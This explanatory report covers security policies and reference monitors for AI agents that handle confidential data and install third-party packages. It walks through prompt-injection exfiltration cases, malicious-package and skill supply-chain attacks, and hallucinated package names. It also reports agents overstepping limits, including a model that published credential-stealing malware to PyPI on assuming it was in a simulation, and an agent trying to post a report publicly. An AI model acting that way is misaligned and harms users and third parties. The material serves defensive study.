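# Contextual and stateful security policies for AI agents that read confidential data and install third-party packages

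## What are these agents, and what does a security policy do for them?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A person writes a request in ordinary language, and the model opens a file or runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. Companies use agents for programming and office work, so the same agent may open a confidential spreadsheet and, a few minutes later, download and run software written by a stranger. A security policy is a set of rules that determines which actions the agent may take. In the simplest policies, the rules never change. Contextual and stateful policies can allow an action in one case and block it in another, depending on the user's task or on what the agent has already done.

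### The agent and its harness

The model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google design for a policy engine, describes a loop in which the harness gives the model the user's request and the history of earlier tool calls with their results, and the model either names the next tool call or declares the task complete. A tool call is a request for one action, with its details filled in, such as "send this text to this address". Some tools only fetch information and others change something. A command-line tool can do both, because it can run almost any program on the machine.

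Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the choice of an action into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

f is the model, p the user's request, Tr the sequence of actions and results so far, and M a memory that persists from one task to the next. The agent samples its next action aₜ with probabilities that depend on everything to the right of the bar. A sentence that a tool returned at step 3 can therefore influence the agent's action at step 30, and the same request can lead to different actions on different runs.

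A session is the stretch of work over which a policy keeps one history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, defines the session as an append-only log of everything that happened. The service stores this log outside the model's context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once). On a long task, the harness may summarise or drop older text to make room. A policy that relied on the window would then lose the record of a confidential file the agent had read two hours earlier, but the log would still contain it.

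### How the agent comes to hold confidential data

Often somebody has connected the agent to the company's documents. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes agents that read and edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides. Files on the engineer's own disk are even easier to reach. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, commands that print or search files, such as `cat` and `grep`, normally run without a permission prompt. A copy of a code repository includes its whole history, even files that someone deleted years ago.

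Credentials are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as documents. Programs often receive passwords and access keys through environment variables, named values that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of add-ons for agents, notes that these variables gather the secrets of several services in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace in the file system. Anthropic's own service originally ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment variables to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the isolated area where the generated code runs.

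However a tool's result enters the model's input, the model can copy or rephrase it in anything it writes afterwards, such as source code, a commit message or a search query.

### What installing a package does

A package is a bundle of software that outside authors publish in a public registry, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, count over 3.57 million packages on npm, which lets people publish with minimal checks. The agent installs a package with one short command, `npm install` followed by the package's name, which triggers many other steps.

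The installer first resolves the package name to a version. According to npm's documentation, a bare name usually resolves to the version tagged "latest" in the registry. If the project has a lock file, which lists the exact versions from an earlier installation, npm uses those versions as long as they fit the project's stated requirements. Without a lock file, the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

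Next npm fetches the package, its dependencies, and whatever those depend on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a study of attacks through setup instructions, cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that an average npm installation means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers. The agent named only one package, and probably nobody looked at the rest.

A package can declare install scripts, which are commands named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. Bun's *Lifecycle scripts*, the documentation for an installer that competes with npm, calls them arbitrary shell commands. Their legitimate use is to build or fetch the right binary file for the user's machine. For years npm ran them automatically, before any of the package's own code was called, and with all the rights of the user who ran the installer, including access to files, the network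 and environment variables. Guo and colleagues report that only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but a single one deep in a chain of dependencies is enough for an attack.

npm changed this step in July 2026. Version 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), no longer runs the scripts of dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. The installer skips them and then lists the affected packages for someone to approve or refuse. Older versions of npm still run the scripts automatically, and older descriptions of npm reflect that behaviour. Python's installer, pip, has not made the same change. Its *Secure installs* states that an installation by default involves running arbitrary code from the packages, and that users who want to avoid this must tell pip to accept only prebuilt ones.

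The package can still do harm if its install scripts are skipped, because its code also runs when a program imports it, for instance when the agent tests code it has just written. *LivePI* (2026), a set of attacks for testing agents, includes a plausible-looking repository whose utility modules run hostile code when imported, so the attack does not need to persuade the model of anything. In one variant, the code loads mail settings from the agent's email add-on, searches a made-up user profile for files that look like cryptocurrency wallets, and emails a redacted report to the testers.

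### Prompt injection

Other attacks do work by persuasion. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as the same kind of input and cannot reliably tell them apart. Sinha and Zaharia, in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, demonstrate it on an agent that reviews a company's vendors. A line added to the review checklist, which was on a shared wiki, asked for a copy of the finished summary to go to an outside "compliance archive", and the agent emailed confidential pricing terms to that address. Instructions in a document can also be legitimate, since a user may ask an agent to carry out the tasks on a list. Siu and colleagues therefore define an indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from a source without authority and leads to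 an action that does not serve the user's objective. A filter that looks only for commands in the text cannot test either condition.

### The reference monitor

Because nobody can count on the model to resist every such instruction, designers put the check outside it, in a component called a reference monitor. Irvine, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces the idea to the "Anderson Report" of 1972. The monitor receives every action the agent proposes before the action runs, and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or ask, which pauses the work until a person decides. If the answer is deny, the harness does not execute the action and usually passes the refusal back to the model, which can then look for another way to do the task.

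A monitor must check an action before it happens, because an alarm raised after an email has gone out cannot recover the price list attached to it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a design that checks the requests programs make to the operating system, distinguishes a monitor from tools that observe events and react afterwards.

A US government security control, reproduced as CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. A language model falls far short of the last requirement, which is one reason not to leave enforcement to the agent's own judgement. In Claude Code, for example, the program enforces deny, ask and allow rules written by users. It checks them in that order and applies the first match. Instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts but, according to Anthropic's documentation, not what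 the program permits.

### Static, contextual and stateful policies

The monitor only applies a policy, and policies differ in what they take into account.

A static policy is fixed in advance and always produces the same decision for the same tool call. For example, "Ask a person before any push to a repository" is a static rule because it depends only on the proposed call.

Under a contextual policy, whether an action is allowed also depends on the circumstances, above all the user's task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed writing a new policy for each request, arguing that no rule-writer can foresee every situation a general-purpose agent will face. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the need with a tool that sends money. The same call can be right when the user has asked the agent to refund somebody and theft when the user has asked for a summary of the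 inbox.

A stateful policy decides whether to allow an action based on what has already happened in the session. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The monitor allows the first attempt and refuses the second, even if the first failed at the mail server, because the attempt itself uses up the permission. The monitor also checks that the recipient matches the address an earlier directory lookup returned, so it rejects an address suggested by some other document.

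*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines such a monitor in general terms as an initial state μ₀, a decision function that takes the current state and the proposed call, and an update function that changes the state after each step. For example, the update might withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. If the state never changes, the policy's decisions don't depend on earlier steps.

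The two properties are independent. A list of permitted tools written for one request is contextual but keeps no history. A company-wide rule against pushing code after opening a confidential file is stateful, but it is the same for every task. Some requests need a policy with both properties. If the user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", the request shows that the user wants a payment made, but the agent has to read the list of transactions to learn the recipient and the amount.

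The vocabulary is not settled. Databricks, which develops the Omnigent software, calls a policy "contextual" if it keeps track of what a session has done. *Sapien*, a paper from Google, calls such a policy "stateful". Siu and colleagues use "context" more broadly, to cover the request, the history, the memory, the state of the environment, the authenticated users and the permissions. Google's usage is the most practical because it separates errors in judging what the user wanted from errors in the record of what the agent did.

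### The price-list example

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to build a price calculator from the company's confidential price list. The agent reads the list (R), installs an npm package to handle currencies (I), and pushes the finished code to a shared repository (P). Some people with access to the repository, including outside contractors, aren't allowed to see the price list. The engineer wants all three steps, and a good way to finish the job is to push code that contains the calculation but no prices, and that loads the prices at run time from a place as well protected as the original list.

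*Introducing Omnigent* (Zaharia, Uhlenhuth and Zumar) contains the nearest published parallel, an example rule that requires a person to approve any push after an agent has downloaded a new package from npm. The rule covers I followed by P but doesn't depend on R, so it would apply equally to a session in which the agent never read the price list.

The price list could leak in three ways. First, the package may be malicious, in which case its code can search the disk for the agent's working copy of the prices, or collect credentials from the environment, and send what it finds to the package's author. Second, the package's documentation might contain injected instructions telling the agent to include "complete sample data" in the repository, and the agent might comply. Third, the agent may make a mistake without any attacker involved, such as typing the real prices into the source code because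 that was the quickest way to get the tests to pass. Tiffany and colleagues mention another unprompted mistake, in which a web-browsing agent got a "not found" message, looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

Researchers differ on how much of this to assume. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or falls for planted text, while the *Sapien* design allows for an attacker who may control the model completely. For a monitor that checks tool calls, the difference between an injected instruction and an honest mistake hardly matters here, since both lead to the same proposed push with prices in it and the same rule stops both. The malicious package is harder to stop. If its code runs during I, it acts without making any tool call of its own and can leak the prices before the agent proposes P.

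## Why does a fixed list of permissions fail for such an agent?

For the price calculator, a fixed list of permissions must allow or deny each of three actions: reading the price list (R), installing the currency package (I) and pushing the code to the shared repository (P). There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible lists.

| Actions allowed | What the engineer gets | How the prices can still leak |
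|---|---|---|
| R, I, P | The finished job | Through the package or the push |
| R, I | A calculator that nobody else can use | Through the package |
| R, P | A calculator without the currency package | Through the push |
| I, P | A calculator written without sight of the prices | Through the package, if the price list is on the same disk |
| R | An unshared draft without the package | No route |
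| I | An unshared draft written without sight of the prices | Through the package, if the price list is on the same disk |
| P | A calculator with neither the package nor sight of the prices | No route |
| None | An unshared draft with neither | No route |

Only the list that allows all three actions lets the agent finish the job, and it leaves both routes open. Each of the other seven lists blocks something the engineer asked for, and four of them still leave a route open.

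The engineer could avoid R by giving the agent the column names and a few invented prices. This is good practice for a simple calculator, but it stops working when the code depends on what is in the list, such as a discount that applies to only some customers. It also requires the engineer to know in advance what the agent will need.

Adding entries to the list would not help, because the call does not show whether a push is good or bad. The command `git push origin main` specifies a destination and a branch, and it is the same whether the commits contain a formula or the whole price list. A rule based only on the command must therefore treat both pushes alike. Siu and colleagues conclude from similar cases that security is a relation between an action and its context. The number of actions also matters. Zaharia and colleagues note that a sales representative's agent may reasonably email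 a customer, but thousands of such emails suggest a compromise or a bug.

### Limits on the details of a call

A finer list can also restrict the details of a call, such as the recipient of an email or the address of a repository. A rule that limited email to colleagues would have stopped the vendor-review agent from sending pricing terms to an outside "compliance archive". Destination checks also stop unsafe actions that an agent chooses on its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked the attempt.

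In the price-list example, however, the shared repository is the correct destination for the code, so it belongs on any list of approved repositories. Removing it would only make P a denied action again.

Attackers can also send stolen data to approved destinations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could by default contact only certain web domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. In January 2026 the security firm Prompt Armor showed that injected instructions could include an attacker's API key, so that the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The programmer Simon Willison covers this case in one of his *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. Google's programming tool Antigravity had a similar gap in November 2025, because its approved domains included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address that logs incoming requests.

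A series of permitted requests can also leak confidential data. Claude's web-fetching tool accepted addresses typed by the user, addresses returned by a search, and links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a false notice instructing the model to spell out the user's name by following the links. Each choice among 26 links gives the site's owner log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, although each request complied with the rule. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

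The details of an installation call are even less informative, because a package's name doesn't show what its code will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* therefore treats broad rules for package managers as permission to run anything. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that allow any shell command, any Python script or any package manager's run command. It makes an exception for installing packages already declared in the project's manifest, its list of dependencies. The engineer's currency package is new, so the exception does not cover it.

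Users often write such broad rules anyway. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

### Withholding one capability

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent into fetching private data and sending it out if the agent has three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Willison distrusts filters that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is unacceptable in web security, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three capabilities.

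Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties without a fresh session, the agent must be supervised through human approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the last item on Willison's list because it includes changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a record.

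Neither text classifies package installation, but most of the classification follows from their definitions. Installing a package gives the session property A because the package's documentation and the installer's messages enter the model's input. It also gives the session property C because it changes the machine and can run code that contacts the network. Reading the price list adds property B. The engineer's session therefore has all three properties after R and I, before the agent has proposed any push. On Willison's list, the documentation counts as untrusted content, and the package's code provides external communication whenever it can reach the network, as it normally can on an ordinary laptop.

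An installation can do damage even in a session with no private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as safe, although the two together can cause harm without any secrets. Meta says its rule supplements older principles such as least privilege and does not cover agents' mistakes.

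Meta's example of a programming agent keeps B and C and restricts A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. For packages, the filter would have to cover every author in the dependency tree, including those who wrote packages the agent never named. Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. The engineer's agent could install the package first, lose its outbound connections, and then read the prices and write the code. The agent could then no longer leak the prices through a push, and the package couldn't leak them either if the block also covered its code. The engineer would have to push the code instead of the agent.

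This procedure is sensible, but it is no longer a fixed list, because permission to push depends on whether the agent has read the prices. Zaharia and colleagues' Omnigent software supports such rules.

Starting a new session helps less against an installed package than against injected text. The new context window contains none of the package's documentation, but the package remains on the disk, and its code runs again when the agent next tests the calculator.

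Some products restrict outbound communication throughout a session. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison praises it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone and removed some functionality. It suits a lawyer asking questions about a contract better than an engineer who needs the agent to push code at the end of a task.

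### Asking a person each time

Adding "ask" as a third answer gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lists. Nineteen of them still deny something the engineer needs. Of the remaining eight, one allows everything and seven rely on a person's judgement in at least one step.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. Most of these prompts are for routine commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

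Anthropic's controlled study provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

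Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers risked less in a test environment than an engineer would on a real project. Neither fact easily explains why refusals fell as the prompts accumulated. The price-list push is also harder to judge than the study's cases, because the prompt would show an ordinary command to an approved repository. To refuse it for the right reason, the engineer would have to remember what the agent had read and inspect the commits.

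Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The Rule of Two has the same weakness because it relies on human approval when a task needs all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that it can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

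Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't measure vigilance, since some of them presumably just want a different design. If a prompt before the push mentioned that the agent had read the price list earlier, the engineer would have relevant information on which to base a decision. The monitor needs a record of the session to produce such a prompt.

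### Relying on the model

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, so it is unclear whether the agent needs a stricter policy at all. In July 2026, the evaluator Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without added safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's models was 0.09%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with its automatic review on and in 19.03% with full access.

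These are strong results for Anthropic's models, with some limits. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned to the current model might succeed more often. Repetitions of the same scenario are also not independent. If all ten repetitions always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 cases per model, and a true attack success rate of 4% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

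A malicious package presents a different problem because its instructions can look like ordinary documentation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a hypothetical package that tells developers to fetch model files with a small command-line program before running the tests. That program is another malicious package, and it sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against such instructions. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated that a third-party library could cause Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's code when a user asked them to review the library for security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists Sonnet 5 among the affected models.

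Even perfect resistance to injection would leave two of the price list's three possible leaks open: the agent's own mistake and the malicious package.

### What the undecidability theorem proves

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed permissions fail on the basis of a theorem they present. It states that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether some input could lead it to generate actions that violate a given set of permissions.

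The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program M, given input w, will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can solve it. Suppose that a perfect verifier of agents existed. For any M and w, we could build an agent with the instruction to ignore everyone, simulate M on w, and delete the root directory if and only if M stops. This agent is unsafe exactly when M stops, so the verifier would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no perfect verifier can exist.

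The theorem rules out certifying every possible agent before it runs, but a monitor can still block a forbidden call when the agent proposes one. For example, a monitor that refuses every deletion of the root directory would protect that directory from the agent in the proof, whether or not M stops. The monitor does not need to determine whether M stops, because it only compares each proposed call with a rule. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular agents, including simple ones that can take only a few kinds of action.

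Shi and colleagues extend the argument to context-aware checks. They write that a harmless-looking command that lists files may be preparation for one that deletes them, and that a checker would have to simulate the agent's whole future to foresee this. But a monitor can allow the listing and block the deletion when the agent attempts it. Shi and colleagues also argue that no filter can perfectly identify the inputs that will divert an agent from its purpose. This limits filters on incoming text, but a monitor of outgoing calls can block a push without identifying the sentence that led to it.

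Installation poses a more serious problem because it is undecidable whether an arbitrary package will ever send data out. No general procedure can determine this before the code runs, so a monitor of tool calls has to decide whether to allow `npm install` without knowing.

Shi and colleagues themselves propose a decision at run time. Their rule divides trust by risk:

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

The safety margin ratio (SMR) is T_B × T_I / R_P, where T_B is the trust placed in the information the agent has taken in, T_I is the trust in its current intention, and R_P is the potential damage of the action. The action goes ahead if the ratio is above an upper threshold, the system refuses it if the ratio is below a lower one, and a person decides in between. Suppose the lower threshold is 1, the upper is 1.5, the push has a risk of 0.5, and both trust values start at 0.9. The ratio is 0.81 / 0.5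 = 1.62, so the push goes ahead. If an unknown package's documentation lowers T_B to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.72 and the system refuses the same push. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

Choosing which calls to forbid is hard even with a capable model as the judge. In an early test of auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a push that overwrites history, but had wrongly judged that the user had authorized it. The choice is also hard in the price list example, where a rule against every push after R would stop the leak but also block the engineer's good push, which contains the formula and no prices. To tell the two pushes apart, a monitor must check what the commits contain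 and who can read the repository.

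## How can confidential data get out when an agent installs software?

Installing software can leak confidential data by six main routes. The data can leave through code inside the package, through instructions in text the agent reads, or through a package the agent installs by mistake. It can also leave in the agent's own output, in traffic to permitted hosts, or through a change to the machine that takes effect in a later session. A monitor that inspected every push for prices would miss most of these routes, and attackers often combine several of them.

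### Code inside the package

This route does not depend on the model. The package's code has to run, read something valuable and send it out, and on an ordinary laptop it can usually do all three. It doesn't have to find the price list, because a stolen credential can give access to the document store that the list came from.

The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes one such theft through codexui-android, a working tool for Codex users. For a month, each time a developer ran the package, it read the file where Codex keeps its login tokens and sent the contents to an attacker's server. One of the tokens never expires, so a thief can impersonate the developer indefinitely. The malicious code was only in the npm build, not in the project's public repository, so an agent that read the repository before installing the package would have found nothing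 wrong.

Attackers can also put the harmful code in a dependency. ReversingLabs, a software security company, traced a campaign from September 2025 that used a plausible toolkit for the Solana cryptocurrency network. Version 1.0.2 of the toolkit added a data-stealing package as a dependency, which a reviewer who had approved an earlier version would not have seen. ReversingLabs began detecting the stealer on September 25, and npm removed it on October 7.

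Version 12 of npm, which skips install scripts by default, stops only the malware that relies on them. OSV's *MAL-2026-10399* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an imitation of OpenAI's Codex package that lists the real package as a dependency to look legitimate and uses an install script to download further malware. The package indexed-btree did not use an install script. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026), its loader, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware, was in the code that runs when a program uses the package. The registry had logged millions of downloads of indexed-btree, though that figure does not show how many machines the loader infected.

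A worm can use stolen credentials to spread. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm searched infected machines for publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of the victims' own npm packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 affected packages.

The Shai-Hulud worm was still causing damage a year later. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a case that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over a running session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI. Once installed, the package stole access tokens, repository secrets and source code. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 internal repositories and infected a package in the company's own namespace. If the engineer's price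 list had been in one of the stolen repositories, it would have been stolen as well.

A tool-call monitor can check only the command that starts a package's code, such as an installation or a test run. A scanner can examine the package before the code runs. While it runs, an operating-system monitor can detect that a currency package has opened a confidential price list. A network proxy, a server through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can detect a connection to an unfamiliar address, but it usually has to rely on the destination because encryption hides the contents.

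### Instructions in documentation and package text

Text that accompanies a package can cause a leak even if the package's code is harmless. The leak happens only if the agent reads the text, the model follows the instructions in it, and the agent's tools permit the resulting action.

On January 28, 2026, an attacker opened an issue (a public problem report) in the repository of the programming agent Cline. Its title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular repository. According to an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get the malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which went out as an official update. The attack therefore depended on weaknesses in how Cline built its releases as well as on the injected title.

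Harmful instructions can also come from outside the repository. In a demonstration made public around the start of July 2026, Mozilla's security programme 0DIN attacked Claude Code with a GitHub repository that contained no malicious code. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* that the researchers hid the attack in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of host names, and that Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error. This opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists exposed credentials among the dangers. A scan of the repository would have found nothing, but a single demonstration does not show how often the attack would work.

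The AI Now Institute developed an attack that required only that a user ask an agent to review a library. The institute spread the injected text across the library's files, which probably makes it harder to find with a scanner that checks one file at a time.

Skills are especially suited to this kind of attack because they are add-ons that consist largely of written instructions, so an agent that follows those instructions is using the skill as intended. The security company Zenity Labs found a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had been installed many times. They then added instructions to collect and send out SSH keys (used to log in to other machines),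 cloud credentials, environment files and other secrets.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million displayed installations when researchers noticed it late on August 1, 2026. The number of victims is unknown because the counter tracks installations rather than people. Defenders were much faster to spot paperclip-ai, another release by the same attacker, which they found within an hour on July 20.

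Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend heavily on what counts as dangerous. Trent cites a study by the security firm Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Snyk's figure includes careless faults such as exposed passwords. The lower figure is closer to the share of skills that are deliberately malicious, although it leaves out any that the analysts failed to confirm.

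Each action the agent takes on such instructions is a tool call, so a monitor can record it. But these actions are hard to distinguish from ordinary work, since an agent that deploys a program may also need to read a cloud credential. The monitor can distinguish them better if it tracks whether the agent has just read a stranger's text. If the agent follows an instruction to run a script, however, the monitor records only one call, and what the script then does is as hard to observe as the code in a malicious package.

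### A wrong package

An agent can install malware even if nobody has planted instructions telling it to. The attacker needs a package name that agents use but nobody owns, and an agent that can install packages without a careful check.

Models invent some of these names. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, asked several models 2,500 programming questions and recorded the packages they invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* gives the example of `huggingface-cli`, a wrong name that the models repeatedly gave for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

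*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) measured how often 16 models invent package names. On average, the commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open-source models 21.7%. The overall figure was 19.7%, and *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still quoted it in August 2026. The rate in practice is probably lower now, because the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and a current agent can look up a name before installing the package. Looking up the name is not enough if an attacker has already registered it, because the package then exists.

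An invented package name leads to malware only if an attacker has registered it. If a model invented 5% of its package names and attackers had registered 1% of those inventions, one recommendation in 2,000 would lead to malware. The 1% is an assumption, and attackers can raise the real share by registering the names that models repeat most often. When Spracklen and colleagues ran a sample of prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could find good names to register by prompting the same model.

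Churchill describes a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, where an agent recommended a package whose name it had made up. An attacker had already registered that name for a package containing malicious code. Softjourn requires a manual check of every package an AI recommends. The engineer who checked this one found that its repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package.

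Company documentation is another source of unowned names. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site to AI agents and often includes installation steps. If a project changes its name or an owner lets a domain lapse, the old instruction may stay in the file. Reports in August 2026 described a search for such instructions by Alon Hertz of Pandex. According to *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026), Hertz found 120 files, each on a different site, that named unregistered packages or domains and together contained 227 install commands.

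Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 faulty references in 8,565 files, while TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives the number of files as 8,265. The figures of 227 and 237 may differ because one counts commands and the other counts references. The 120 affected files are about 1.4% or 1.5% of the total, depending on which file count is used.

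Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came after four minutes, apparently from inside a Fortune 500 company, and one from another followed within the hour, according to an account in Japanese by 三村 (2026), *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*. Dozens more followed. Heaton adds that the packages recorded which program had started each installation, and that these programs included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. These records are stronger evidence than a download count, which also includes automated scanners.

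Hertz also tested five model configurations with two agent programs. In some tests, an agent given only a vendor's name found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package.

In one case, the login service Clerk's documentation for agents referred to a command whose name differed from that of the package containing it. If the command is not on the machine, npm's tool for running commands can look in the registry for a package with the command's name. A real attacker had already registered that name with a package that sent out information about the machine. 三村 reports that Clerk has since corrected the documentation to name the right package.

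Aikido, another security company, found the same weakness in ordinary project instructions. One of its researchers registered 14 package names that instructions and scripts mentioned but nobody had published. About six months later, the packages had been downloaded 121,539 times. Aikido also describes an invented name that spread from skill to skill as people copied the text without checking it. The researcher claimed that name before an attacker did, so no one was harmed.

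It is uncertain how often agents read llms.txt files. Common Crawl, a web archive, cites a study by the marketing company Semrush in which two months of logs from one site showed no visits to the file by four well-known AI crawlers. But crawlers collect pages in bulk, whereas Hertz's reports came from coding agents working on a task, and an attacker needs only a few such agents.

Names can also collide among the tools an agent already has. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes a malicious tool called `report` that the agent's software selects ahead of the genuine `report_finance`. A query containing confidential figures would then go to the malicious tool, so the malware would not need to search the disk for them.

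A monitor can read the package's name in the install command, and the registry's record also shows the package's age and publisher. On the network, the installation looks like any other download from npm or PyPI.

### The agent's own output

The agent may send the data out itself, in a push, an email or a package it publishes. This requires only that the model has the confidential data in its input and that the agent has permission to publish something.

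Confidential data may leak in a changed form. Suppose the price list gives a licence price of €249, and the agent writes a test to check that three licences cost €747. Anyone who reads the test can work out the price, but a search for exact matches with the price list would let the test through because the number 249 doesn't appear in it.

A push can also send confidential data that is missing from the final version of the code. If the agent commits the price list by accident and deletes it in the next commit, the push still sends both commits. A monitor therefore has to inspect every new commit.

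When an agent publishes a package, npm by default packs most of the files in the project folder, so the package can include a working file that the agent never committed. A monitor that approved the contents of the repository would have to inspect the packed archive separately.

Removing a package afterwards may be too late. Trent summarises an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet because the isolation had failed. The model found setup instructions for a Python package that did not exist, so it registered a PyPI account and published a package of that name containing code to steal credentials. In its reasoning, the model noted that publishing real malware would be inappropriate, but it proceeded on the assumption that the environment was a simulation.

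The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's defences removed it. By then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to further infrastructure.

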